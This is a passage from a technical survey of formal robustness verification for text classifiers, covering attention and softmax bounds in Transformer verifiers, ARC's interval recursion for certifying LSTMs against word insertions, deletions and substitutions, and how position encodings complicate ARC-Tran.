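The formula for each attention weight uses only differences between scores, so if a perturbation raises all scores equally, the shared symbols cancel and the weight doesn't change. The formula also avoids a multiplication that Shi and colleagues need. DeepT then constrains the weights to sum to 1, which the interval rule for attention does not do.

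Bonaert and colleagues reported average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. This figure can be misleading, because ratios of radii become huge when the weaker method's radius is close to zero. On three-layer Yelp models, for example, linear relaxation certifies radii about a hundred million times larger than interval bounds do, but its radii still cover only 7% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word.

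DeepT also produced the first Transformer certificates for long sentences in which every word may be replaced by a synonym at the same time, which is closer to what a user of text classifiers wants. The verifier encloses each word's synonyms in a region and proves that the label stays the same for all combinations. Checking the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer on the sentences tested. The edits are still substitutions, so the number of words in a sentence doesn't change.

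### Tighter bounds on the softmax

Both verifiers bound the softmax in pieces, using straight lines for the exponentials and the reciprocal, and each piece adds error. Wei and colleagues replace the lines with curves wherever a lower bound can be convex or an upper bound concave. A convex optimiser can work with such curves directly.

Their better bounds start from the logarithm of the weight, which is minus the log-sum-exp function (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials). Log-sum-exp is convex. For the upper bound, only the final step from the logarithm back to the weight needs a straight-line bound.

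The bounds can be compared on two tokens whose scores differ by an unknown amount between $-2$ and $2$. When the difference is 0, each token's weight is 0.5, and the composed linear bounds on it are 0.21 and 0.91. Keeping the exponentials and the reciprocal curved lowers the upper bound to 0.79. The log-sum-exp bounds are 0.32 and 0.67, about half as far apart as the linear ones.

Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is at least as tight as the other two for any number of tokens. They prove the same for the lower bound only when there are two tokens. With more tokens, the log-sum-exp lower bound is occasionally looser than the others, though in some settings its average error was smaller by a factor of three or more.

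*Galileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the bounds linear but relaxes the softmax as one function of all its scores. A plane fitted to this function can account for scores that push a weight in opposite directions, which is impossible with lines fitted to one exponential at a time. Another approach is to replace the model's softmax with sparsemax, so that mixed-integer programming can find the exact worst case. However, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, judge this less scalable than relaxation.

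### Choosing between the two planes

Liu and colleagues return to the product. Two upper planes, $U_1$ and $U_2$, both lie above $xy$, so the smaller of the two does as well. That minimum is a surface with a fold in it, and carrying folds through a network would double the number of cases at each product. They avoid this by writing the minimum with a ReLU:

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

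Verifiers have bounded ReLU for years. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Substituting that line gives $(1 - \alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2$, which is again a single plane. Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers the choice made in 2020, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the plane from the other side of the box. The same method works for the lower planes.

In the small network the first plane gave $m \geq -\tfrac{7}{3}$ and the second gave $m \geq 0$. A blend with $\alpha = 0.8$ gives

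$$m \geq \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{15}(u + v),$$

which is never below $\tfrac{2}{3}$. That is a proof. Neither plane could certify this network, but a mixture of them does.

Bounding a real Transformer requires choosing a value of $\alpha$ for every product in every attention layer. The slower version of the method, o-BuFFeT, treats these values as parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive. The faster version, r-BuFFeT, uses a rule to set each value to 0 or 1 according to the range of $U_1 - U_2$. However, the paper's formula for that range always gives equal and opposite endpoints, so the rule would have no basis for choosing between 0 and 1. Any benefit from the rule must come from computing tighter ranges than the formula gives.

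Liu and colleagues tested ten models on SST and Yelp. Eight were Transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed form of BERT. They ran 140 verification tasks on each model, allowing changes to one word's embedding, measured in the $\ell_1$ norm. The baseline was the 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues.

With one layer, the new method made little or no difference. At six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times larger with the fast version and up to 3.6 times larger with the optimised version. On TinyBERT, the best gain was a factor of about 2.7. These figures are the largest improvements on any task, not averages. The fast version did worse than the baseline on some tasks, mostly with deeper models, and the optimised version did worse in one case.

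The optimised version pays for its accuracy in time. The table gives average seconds per task on SST.

| Model | 2020 baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Across both datasets, the optimised version takes between 33 and 97 times as long as the baseline. In one example, it started from random values of $\alpha$ and needed about 600 steps to exceed the baseline's margin, although 100 were enough for a proof. In another, the baseline failed to find a proof, but the optimised version found one after about 800 steps.

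The improvement looks more modest in an appendix to the paper, where Liu and colleagues compared lower bounds on the margin for the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius. The log-sum-exp softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues raised the baseline's lower bound by 1.18% on average, o-BuFFeT raised it by 0.46%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%. The two methods tighten different operations, so it makes sense to use both. But it is hard to predict what a typical user would see from an average gain of half a percent at one radius and a best case of 3.6 at another depth. The main experiments also don't include DeepT or *Galileo*, so it is unclear how far the optimised planes improve on the best earlier verifiers.

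### What relaxing one operation at a time costs

Blending the planes can't remove all of their error. At the centre of the example's box, where $u = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the product $uv$ is 1, but both upper planes equal 2.5, and so does every blend of them.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) generalizes this observation. A linear upper bound that holds at two opposite corners of a box must be too high in the middle whenever the function curves upward between those corners. A verifier that relaxes operations separately introduces this error at each operation, and the errors add up. The true worst case is a single input, which usually can't be the worst for every operation at once. The paper derives a lower limit on the total error for one layer of operations, which holds for any choice of slopes. The limit applies to the part of the function that a first-order approximation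 leaves out.

Ataei also traces the computational difficulty to the product of a changing query with a changing key, rather than to the softmax. If the scores may range freely over a box and the values are fixed, sorting finds the exact worst case. But finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for a single attention head with only two tokens that vary in boxes.

Lists of allowed words are much easier. Suppose the query is fixed, and token $j$ has a score $s_j$ and contributes a value $h_j$ to the output along the direction of interest. The output can reach a level $\lambda$ exactly when

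$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \geq 0$$

for some choice of words. Each term depends on one token only, so a verifier can pick the best candidate for each position separately and then search for the highest $\lambda$ that works. If the query word can change too, the verifier repeats this for each of its candidates. The result is the exact worst case over all combinations of synonyms, without listing the combinations. It holds for one head that reads the words directly. After the first layer, each token's vector depends on all the words, and the candidates at different positions are no longer independent.

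For queries that vary over continuous sets, Ataei relaxes the whole attention head at once. The method introduces a new variable for each product of unknowns, such as an attention weight times the movement of its token, and arranges these variables in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. So, among other things, the variables for $u^2$ and $v^2$ limit how large the variable for $uv$ can be. An exponential cone constraint gives an exact lower bound on the exponential, and a straight line bounds it from above.

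The error of this relaxation shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. Halving the radius roughly halves how far the head's output can move, but it cuts the error to a quarter. No earlier Transformer verifier had a guarantee on how its error scales.

The experiments covered all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on five short prompts. Each token vector a head reads could move within a ball whose radius was a fraction of the vector's length. The table gives the median error as a share of the distance the head's output can move. The simpler certificate in the last column bounds the attention weights and the values separately.

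| Radius relative to token length | Conic relaxation | Simpler certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 32.2% |
| 2% | 21.2% | 34.9% |

The error grew as the radius to the power 2.04, fitted over the three smallest radii, which is close to the predicted power of 2. Ataei also compared the certificate with CROWN, the linear method for feed-forward networks that Shi and colleagues extended, and with a version of CROWN that optimises its slopes. The conic certificate was tighter on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The library that ran CROWN already used the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, so the advantage isn't due to an outdated treatment of the softmax.

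The conic method is also slow. With a varying query, the median solve took 22 seconds for a head attending to 5 tokens, 115 seconds for 9 tokens and 382 seconds for 13. Those times are for one head on a processor without a graphics card, whereas the 2020 method needs about 11 seconds on two graphics cards for an entire six-layer classifier. The conic method bounds one head's output in one direction when vectors inside the model move within a small ball. This doesn't certify a classifier's label, and substituting a synonym can move those vectors in ways that no such ball describes.

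### The position encoding as a constant

Every method in this section requires the original text and the edited text to have the same number of tokens. Position encodings then cause no trouble. If the model adds a vector $p_i$ to the word embedding $t_i$, and an edit changes the word to one with embedding $t_i'$, the input at that position moves by

$$(t_i' + p_i) - (t_i + p_i) = t_i' - t_i.$$

The encoding still affects the model's output, but it is a known constant. Adding it to the embedding shifts the centre of the ball without changing its radius, so a verifier needs no further step to account for it.

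Shi and colleagues fix the input length by defining a perturbation set that pairs each perturbed embedding with the original at the same position. DeepT's synonym regions also pair embeddings by position. The softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues apply to a fixed number of scores, each with its own lower and upper limit.

The 2026 work still assumes a fixed input length. Liu and colleagues define the input as a matrix with one row per word, require the perturbed matrix to have the same shape, and measure the change row by row. They don't mention position encodings and, with this definition, don't need to. Ataei fixes the query's position and the set of tokens it attends to, and lets each token vary around its original vector. Because GPT-2 adds position vectors before the first layer, each token's original vector already includes one. Even the exact method for lists of words only allows alternatives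 at each existing position and can't add or remove positions.

After a deletion, the later words take the position vectors of their former neighbours, so the encodings no longer cancel.

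## Certifying LSTMs against insertions, deletions and substitutions

An LSTM adds no position vectors to its word embeddings. Deleting a word changes the network's state when it processes each later word, but not that word's embedding. This makes LSTMs easier to certify than Transformers against edits that change the text's length, but the first certificates for recurrent networks also required a fixed number of words.

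### Certificates at fixed length

An LSTM's state $h_i$ has two parts, a hidden vector $a_i$ and a cell vector $c_i$. At each word the network updates them by

$$c_i = \sigma(f_i)\,c_{i-1} + \sigma(g_i)\tanh(u_i), \qquad a_i = \sigma(o_i)\tanh(c_i),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and $f_i$, $g_i$, $u_i$ and $o_i$ are weighted sums of the current word's embedding and $a_{i-1}$. As in attention, uncertain quantities multiply each other, and here they do so again at every word.

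*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first to compute guaranteed robustness bounds for LSTMs. It encloses each product, such as $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$, between two planes found by gradient descent, then substitutes these planes backward from the output to the words. A binary search finds the certified radius.

The bounds loosen as the sequence grows. On LSTMs that read handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces, the average certified $\ell_2$ radius was 17%, 13% and 7% of the size of the smallest successful attack that Ko and colleagues found. In their test on text, they moved one word's embedding at a time in short questions. The method was also slow, taking a day on 16 graphics cards to certify 1,000 inputs of 14 pieces.

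Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN* (2021), used zonotopes and derived formulas for the planes that bound each product, so their verifier doesn't have to search for them. On an LSTM that read seven pieces, this cut the running time from about 25 hours to 1.5 hours, but increased the certified radius by only 4%. They mostly tested noise on one piece or one word at a time, and left word substitution to future work. POPQORN's derivation and digit experiment both allow noise on all pieces at once, so Du and colleagues are incorrect when they state that it can't handle this.

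Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to certify LSTMs against word substitution. On IMDB they certified 63.0% of reviews for an LSTM and 74.2% for a convolutional network. They suspected that the bounds loosen along an LSTM's long chain of computation. But a search for adversarial substitutions only lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 64.7%, so tighter bounds could certify at most 1.7 points more for the same model. Most of the gap between the two networks must come from the trained LSTM being less robust, perhaps because loose bounds made it harder to train.

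A toy experiment tested whether an LSTM can remember a word for several steps and still be certified. The network had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training on 4,000 sequences of 3 to 10 words, the LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, so it must have learned to store the first word where no later word could disturb it. Reaching this accuracy required a larger state than the review classifier's and 50 passes through the data before certified training began. The experiment was limited to very short sequences whose middle words had no bearing on the answer.

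All three methods pair each edited word with the original word at the same position, so none can represent a text with one word fewer. Jia and colleagues said they wanted to handle insertions and deletions next.

### Collecting the states of edited prefixes

Zhang and colleagues solved this problem with Abstract Recursive Certification (ARC). ARC takes a perturbation space, written as match-and-replace rules with a limit on how many times each can be applied, and bounds the final states the LSTM can reach on any of the edited strings.

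The method relies on many edited strings sharing a prefix. "To the movie" and "to the film" share the state after "to the", so a verifier can compute that state once and reuse it. The difficulty is finding which strings share a prefix without listing them all.

ARC does this by grouping states according to three things: how many words of the original text the edits have dealt with, how many words the edited version has so far, and how often each rule has fired. Let $k = (k_1, \ldots, k_n)$ list the number of times each of the $n$ rules has fired. Then

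$$H^{k}_{i,j}$$

is the set of states the LSTM can be in after reading an edited version of the first $j$ original words, where the edited version has $i$ words and each rule $r$ has fired exactly $k_r$ times. The starting set $H^{0}_{0,0}$ contains only the zero state.

There are two ways for such an edited version to end. The last original word $x_j$ may be untouched, in which case the LSTM has just read $x_j$. Otherwise some rule $r$ has replaced the last $s_r$ original words with a string $z$ of $t_r$ words. This gives the recursion

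$$H^{k}_{i,j} = \{\mathrm{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in H^{k}_{i-1,\,j-1}\} \;\cup\; \bigcup_{r} \{\mathrm{LSTM}(z, h) : z \in f_r(w_r),\; h \in H^{k - e_r}_{i-t_r,\,j-s_r}\}.$$

$w_r$ consists of the last $s_r$ original words, and the union runs over the rules that match it and have $k_r \geq 1$. The function $f_r$ gives the allowed replacements, and $k - e_r$ is the list $k$ with one use of rule $r$ removed. $\mathrm{LSTM}(z, h)$ is the state the network reaches when it starts in state $h$ and reads the words of $z$ in order. If $z$ is empty, as in a deletion, the state stays at $h$.

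The recursion also enforces the language's ban on overlapping edits, because after applying a rule it goes back past all the words the rule consumed.

The LSTM itself never uses $i$ or $j$. It applies the same function to "movie" whether it is the second word or the third, so the indices are only for bookkeeping.

### One deletion in "to the movie"

For example, a rule with $s = 1$ and $t = 0$ deletes "to" or "the" and can be used at most once. Here $h(\text{to the})$ is the state after reading "to the", and $h_0$ is the zero state. With no deletions, the recursion reads the text and gives $h(\text{to})$, $h(\text{to the})$ and $h(\text{to the movie})$. With exactly one deletion, it computes three more sets of states.

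| Set | If the last original word is untouched | If the rule deletes it | States in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H^{1}_{0,1}$ | impossible | delete "to" from the start | $h_0$ |
| $H^{1}_{1,2}$ | read "the" from $h_0$ | delete "the", keeping $h(\text{to})$ | $h(\text{the})$, $h(\text{to})$ |
| $H^{1}_{2,3}$ | read "movie" from both states above | impossible, since "movie" doesn't match | $h(\text{the movie})$, $h(\text{to movie})$ |

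The last row contains the final states of the two strings with one deletion. Adding the rule that replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies" gives two more cases. For a substitution without a deletion, the LSTM reads either new word from $h(\text{to the})$. For a substitution with a deletion, it reads either new word from $h(\text{the})$ or $h(\text{to})$. The four cases contain $1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9$ final states, one for each string in the perturbation space.

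Reading all nine strings separately would take 21 LSTM steps, and sharing prefixes reduces this to 12. But the recursion as written still keeps a separate state for every different string, so the sets grow as fast as the perturbation space.

### Merging the states into intervals

ARC prevents this growth by storing one interval per coordinate for each set. It makes three changes to the recursion:

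1. It replaces the list of possible new words with the smallest intervals that contain their embeddings.
2. It replaces the LSTM step with the bounding rule of Jia and colleagues, which takes intervals for the word and the state and returns intervals for the next state.
3. It replaces each union with a join.

A made-up network whose state is a single number illustrates the result. Each step computes $h_i = 0.5\,h_{i-1} + x_i$, and the embeddings $x_i$ are 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the", 0.1 for "movie", 0.15 for "film" and 0.2 for "movies".

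After one word is deleted from "to the", the state is 0.4 if "the" remains and 0.2 if "to" remains. ARC joins these into $[0.2, 0.4]$. Reading "movie" halves the interval and adds 0.1, which gives $[0.2, 0.3]$. Reading "film" or "movies" halves it and adds $[0.15, 0.2]$ instead, which gives $[0.25, 0.4]$. The state ends at 0.35 for the unedited text and in $[0.4, 0.45]$ for texts with only a substitution.

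The join of all four results is $[0.2, 0.45]$. If the classifier gives the correct label whenever the final state is above 0.1, this proves robustness on all nine strings. The calculation takes seven steps, although each interval step takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones.

The method is sound because each of the three changes can only add states. If the intervals for the shorter prefixes contain every state those prefixes can reach, then the intervals for the next prefix contain every state it can reach, because the word intervals contain all the allowed words, the bounding rule's output contains all results of the LSTM step, and the join contains both of its inputs. By induction, the final intervals contain the final state of every string in $S(x)$, so the upper bound on the loss computed from them is at least the true worst-case loss.

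In the invented example, both ends of the final interval are states that some string reaches. The bounds are looser for real LSTMs. The same uncertain state feeds all four weighted sums, and the network then multiplies the results, so the dependency problem recurs at each word. Joins loosen the bounds further when the state has several coordinates. If two edits lead to the states $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, their join also contains $(1, 1)$, which neither edit produces.

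### The number of LSTM steps

The set $H^{k}_{i,j}$ has two length indices, which suggests that the number of sets should grow with the square of the text's length. Nearly all of them are empty, however. Every use of rule $r$ changes the length by exactly $t_r - s_r$, so a set can contain a state only if

$$i = j + \sum_r k_r (t_r - s_r).$$

The original prefix's length $j$ and the number of times each rule has been applied determine the edited prefix's length $i$. For example, one deletion makes the edited prefix one word shorter than the original, so ARC needs $H^{1}_{1,2}$ but can ignore $H^{1}_{2,2}$. Each list $k$ of rule counts therefore has at most one non-empty set per original prefix, and there are $\prod_r(\delta_r + 1)$ such lists.

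For each non-empty set, ARC tries every rule that might have produced the last word. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the number of LSTM steps as

$$O\Big(|x| \cdot n \prod_{r=1}^{n} \delta_r\Big),$$

treating the length of the replacements as a constant. The work grows in proportion to the text's length, but it multiplies with each new rule. This is affordable for two or three rules with small budgets and would soon become expensive for twenty.

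The saving is large even on short texts. In the earlier example, an attacker may duplicate two words and replace two in a text of twenty different words, each with one synonym. The perturbation space has 36,711 strings, and reading them all separately would take more than 730,000 steps. ARC has nine lists $k$ and twenty prefixes, so there are at most 180 non-empty sets after the start. Each set takes at most four steps, one for an untouched word, one for a synonym and two for a duplicated word, so the total is at most 720 steps.

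### Other ways of using the state

The recursion applies directly to a classifier that uses only the final state. For a bidirectional LSTM, which also reads the text backwards, ARC runs the recursion a second time with both the text and the rules reversed.

Classifiers that average the LSTM's states after every word, or apply attention to them, need an extra set of bounds. Suppose a rule swaps the two words in "to the". After one word, the LSTM may be in state $h(\text{the})$, which is missing from the sets above because they include only states reached after completed edits. Zhang and colleagues define larger sets that also include states partway through a replacement. Computing these sets multiplies the amount of computation by the length of the longest replacement.

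ARC also extends to Tree-LSTMs, which combine words along the branches of a sentence's grammatical structure. At each branch the verifier must account for every way of dividing the edits between the two sides, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the product of the edit budgets rather than with the product itself. Deletions need special treatment because they can remove a whole branch if it contains only stop words.

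### Results with deleted stop words

Zhang and colleagues used ARC's bounds for certified training and compared the resulting LSTMs with ones trained in the three other ways described earlier. The table gives percentages on SST2 for the two perturbation spaces that involve deleting stop words, with a budget of 2 for each rule.

| Allowed edits | Training | Plain | Attack | Exhaustive | Certified |
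|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| | Random edits | 84.0 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 5.5 |
| | HotFlip edits | 84.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| | ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Deletions and duplications | Ordinary | 84.6 | 73.7 | 65.2 | 1.2 |
| | Random edits | 84.5 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 0.4 |
| | HotFlip edits | 84.4 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 |

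ARC training lowers plain accuracy by about two points, but it raises exhaustive accuracy above that of HotFlip training by 2.4 points in the first space and 5.9 points in the second. The difference in certified accuracy is much larger, since every model trained another way scores close to zero. HotFlip training makes the LSTM more robust to the allowed edits but no easier to verify. Certified accuracy understates that model's true robustness by about 70 points, compared with about 5 points for the model trained with ARC.

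Bidirectional LSTMs gave similar results. With deletions and synonyms, the ARC-trained model had slightly higher plain accuracy than the ordinary one (83.5% against 83.0%), and ARC certified 70.9% of the test set. ARC did less well on Tree-LSTMs, which chose among five sentiment labels on SST. Plain accuracy fell by about four points, from 50.3%. Certified accuracy was 30.9% with deletions and synonyms and 19.2% with deletions and duplications, respectively 11 and 21 points below exhaustive accuracy. The Tree-LSTMs differ from the other models in both structure and number of labels, so it is unclear from this experiment which difference makes verification harder.

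Zhang and colleagues also tested the hand-written phrase rules for film reviews, allowing each rule to be applied once, along with up to two synonym substitutions. ARC certified 74.2% of the SST2 test set, only 2.9 points below exhaustive accuracy. The ordinary LSTM was easier to verify under these edits than usual, with 21.0% certified.

### Which edits are hard to certify

To separate the effect of deletions from that of synonyms, Zhang and colleagues also trained LSTMs with ARC's bounds for only one of the two edits and listed the strings produced by the other. Certified accuracy against both edits was 15.1% with bounds for deletions alone and 71.1% with bounds for synonyms alone, close to the 72.5% from full ARC training. Most of the benefit of certified training in this space therefore comes from making the network easier to bound when words change. The intervals around synonyms include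 many vectors that belong to no word, whereas a deletion adds no new word vectors.

Larger budgets also reduce certified accuracy more for duplications than for deletions. For deletions and synonyms, certified accuracy was 75.2%, 72.5% and 72.2% at budgets of 1, 2 and 3. For duplications and synonyms, it fell from 63.7% at a budget of 1 to 49.5% at 3. This is probably because an attacker can delete only the few words in a sentence that are on the deletion list, but can duplicate any word, including those that carry the sentiment.

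Zhang and colleagues continued the second series to a budget of 5, where they certified the 41.7% mentioned earlier. Each increase in the budget lowered the percentage certified by less than the one before, from 8.3 points for the first increase to 3.3 for the last. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics card.

### Comparison with other training methods

A3T, an earlier training method that searches for some edits and bounds the effect of others, uses the same perturbation language. On SST2 with deletions and synonyms, A3T's convolutional networks reached 80.2% plain accuracy and 70.2% exhaustive accuracy, compared with 82.5% and 77.0% for ARC's LSTMs. Some of this gap may come from the difference in network type.

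On IMDB, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to two synonyms and compared bidirectional LSTMs trained in three ways. One was the certified training of Jia and colleagues, which prepares a model for any number of substitutions. Another was ASCC, a 2021 method by Dong and colleagues that searches for the worst point within the region spanned by each word's synonyms.

| Training | Plain | Exhaustive | Certified by ARC |
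|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 80.8 | 0.0 |
| ARC | 86.3 | 78.2 | 71.0 |

The first row suggests that training a model against unlimited substitutions lowers its accuracy when the attacker can make only two. The comparison doesn't rank the methods fairly, because that model was trained to withstand far more edits than the test allowed. The ASCC-trained model is the most robust of the three by exhaustive accuracy, but ARC can't certify it on any review.

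### Comparison with other verifiers

Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with POPQORN on the first 100 sentences of SST2, allowing up to three synonyms. POPQORN can't work with a list of words, so they gave it a ball large enough to reach the most distant synonym. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes, about 4,500 times as long.

On the LSTM trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% of the sentences and POPQORN certified 22%, but POPQORN crashed on 45%. Even if the 22% counts every crash as a failure, POPQORN certified only about 40% of the sentences it completed. On the ordinarily trained LSTM, POPQORN did better, certifying 28% to ARC's 5%. POPQORN's planes are evidently tighter than intervals on a network not trained for intervals, even though POPQORN had to cover the larger ball.

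Zhang and colleagues note that ARC could use zonotopes instead of intervals. This might help most with networks that weren't trained against a verifier's bounds, because tighter bounds seem to matter less once training has adapted the network to the verifier. When Du and colleagues trained simpler recurrent networks against their zonotope bounds, the certified radii were only 2% to 4% larger than after training against intervals.

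SAFER, the randomized smoothing method, certifies more IMDB reviews than ARC, but the size of its lead depends on how the model was trained. With one synonym allowed, SAFER certified 87.2% of reviews and ARC 82.0% on the ARC-trained model. On a model trained only with random edits, SAFER certified 90.0% and ARC 0.2%. SAFER has to classify thousands of random variants of each text, but it treats the model as a black box and doesn't need certified training.

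## How insertions and deletions disturb position encodings

ARC, the method that certified LSTMs against deletions, relies on the network treating "movie" the same way whether it is the second word or the third. A Transformer that adds position vectors to its word embeddings doesn't do this. Zhang and colleagues had to deal with this difference in 2024, when they extended ARC to decoder-only Transformers as ARC-Tran.

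### A proof about an input the model never receives

The obvious way to reuse ARC is to replace each word embedding $t_i$ in its input with the sum $e_i = t_i + p_i$, where $p_i$ is the position vector.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the text "to the" and a rule that deletes one word. ARC collects the states the network can reach after the one remaining word, using either $e_1$ or $e_2$ as the input. If "to" remains, $e_1$ is correct. If "the" remains, it is now the first word, so the model receives $t_2 + p_1$, but ARC has used $e_2 = t_2 + p_2$.

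An extra state would only loosen the bounds. Here a state that the model does reach may be missing, so the proof is unsound.

The toy network from the LSTM example can produce such a false proof. Each step computes $h_i = 0.5\,h_{i-1} + e_i$, and the embeddings are 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the" and 0.1 for "movie". Let the position values be $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0$ and $p_3 = 0.3$.

| Text | Final state in the model | Final state if words keep their old position values |
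|---|---|---|
| to the movie | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| the movie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| to movie | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Suppose the classifier is right whenever the final state is above 0.5. The verifier finds only states between 0.6 and 0.775, so it issues a certificate. But the model mislabels "to movie", so an attacker can defeat the certified classifier by deleting one word.

### Adding the position after the edit

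ARC-Tran keeps the word and its place separate until it knows both. It defines

$$e_{i,j} = t_j + p_i,$$

the embedding of the word that was $j$th in the original text and is now $i$th. After "to" is gone, "the movie" enters the model as $e_{1,2}$ and $e_{2,3}$.

ARC's recursion already records both indices, so the verifier doesn't have to work out $i$. For an LSTM, the indices only kept track of the recursion, but here they also specify which vector to add.

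In the toy network, one deletion now goes as follows:

1. Either "to" or "the" remains from the first two words, and it is in first place. The state is $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$ or $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$, and the join is $[0.7, 0.9]$.
2. "Movie" has moved from third place to second, so its input is $0.1 + 0 = 0.1$. Halving the interval and adding 0.1 gives $[0.45, 0.55]$.

Both ends of this interval are true final states. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier now correctly refuses a certificate.

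Another sound method gives each word an interval that covers its input at every position it might take. "The" can be first or second, so its input lies in $[0.4, 0.9]$. "Movie" can be second or third, so its input lies in $[0.1, 0.4]$. This method doesn't need to track what happened to earlier words, but its bounds are much looser.

| Treatment | After one deletion | All three texts | Certificate if the threshold is 0.4? |
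|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shift | $[0.45, 0.55]$ | $[0.45, 0.775]$ | yes |
| Interval over positions | $[0.3, 0.85]$ | $[0.3, 1.025]$ | no |

After one deletion, using intervals over positions makes the result 5.5 times as wide. Its lower end, 0.3, could occur only if "the" and "movie" were both in second place. This is the dependency problem again, because one deletion moves all the later words together, but the intervals let each word move separately.

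The interval treatment gets worse as the budget grows. If an attacker can delete two words and insert two, a word late in the text can end up in any of five positions, while the exact treatment still uses one position at a time. ARC already keeps separate states for each list of rule counts, and for a given prefix that list determines the shift, so using exact positions doesn't add any sets to the recursion.

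### Positions for new words

An inserted word has no index $j$ in the original text, but it has a position in the edited text. If a rule has just written $t_r$ new words and the edited prefix is now $i$ words long, those words occupy positions $i - t_r + 1$ to $i$. The verifier takes each new word's embedding from the vocabulary and adds the encoding for its position. Duplicating "the" in "to the movie" puts the two copies in positions 2 and 3 and moves "movie" to position 4.

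Substitution works the same way. Suppose the attacker can replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", whose toy embeddings are 0.15 and 0.2. If the attacker deletes nothing, the new word is third and its input is in $[0.45, 0.5]$. If the attacker also deletes a word, the new word is second and its input is in $[0.15, 0.2]$. Either way, the position moves the interval without widening it, as in the fixed-length methods. An interval covering both positions would be $[0.15, 0.5]$, seven times as wide.

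Even swapping two words requires adding the position vectors after the edit, although the length doesn't change. When "to the" becomes "the to", the word "the" must receive $p_1$ and "to" must receive $p_2$. Swapping the sums of word and position vectors would leave each word with its old position vector.

### Which attention scores a deletion changes

ARC-Tran's embedding is designed for position vectors that a model adds to its word vectors. Many Transformers encode position in other ways, and a deletion affects their attention differently. The comparison below follows from the formulas for the encodings, not from experiments with verifiers, because ARC-Tran's embedding doesn't cover the other schemes and the 2026 verifier of Liu and colleagues assumes a fixed input size.

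Deleting the tenth word of a 20-word text leaves nine words before the gap and ten after it. In the first layer of a model with causal attention, these words form 190 query-key pairs, counting each word's attention to itself. Both words are before the gap in 45 pairs, both are after it in 55, and they are on opposite sides in 90.

| Encoding | Scores that can change when the 10th word goes | Scores that can change when the 1st word goes |
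|---|---|---|
| Added vectors, learned or sinusoidal | 145 | 190 |
| Relative bias (T5, ALiBi) | 90 | 0 |
| Rotary | 90 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

**Added vectors.** Let $M$ be the product of the model's query and key matrices. The score of a query word with embedding $t$ in place $i$ against a key word with embedding $t'$ in place $l$ is

$$(t + p_i)^\top M (t' + p_l) = t^\top M t' + t^\top M p_l + p_i^\top M t' + p_i^\top M p_l.$$

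The first term doesn't depend on position. If only the query moves, the two terms containing $p_i$ change. If both words move, the last three terms change. Only the 45 pairs before the gap are unaffected. The value vectors of the ten later words also change, because the model computes them from the same sums.

In the learned version, the model looks up each $p_i$ in a table learned during training. Neighbouring rows need not be similar, so moving a word by one place can have a large effect. The table also has a fixed length, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out that learned encodings are undefined beyond the lengths seen in training. If a text already fills the table, an attacker who inserts a word creates an input that the model can't process and no certificate can cover.

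In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) train models to add long numbers. They start the position numbers at a random value each time so that training reaches the whole table of position embeddings. This might also help a text classifier tolerate deletions, since a deletion shifts all later words by the same amount. However, the random start shifts the whole text, while a deletion in the middle leaves the earlier words in place.

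Sinusoidal vectors come from a formula, so they exist for every position. The vector for position $i$ consists of pairs $(\sin \omega i, \cos \omega i)$ with frequencies $\omega$ from 1 down to about 0.0001. Moving a word one place rotates each pair by the angle $\omega$. The fastest pair moves a straight-line distance of 0.96 on a circle of radius 1, while the slowest hardly moves. For a vector with 512 coordinates, a shift of one place changes the whole vector by about 23% of its length. The verifier can calculate this change exactly, but it still has to propagate it through the network.

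**Relative biases.** Here the model computes queries and keys from the words alone and adds a number that depends on the distance between them:

$$q_i \cdot k_l + b(i - l).$$

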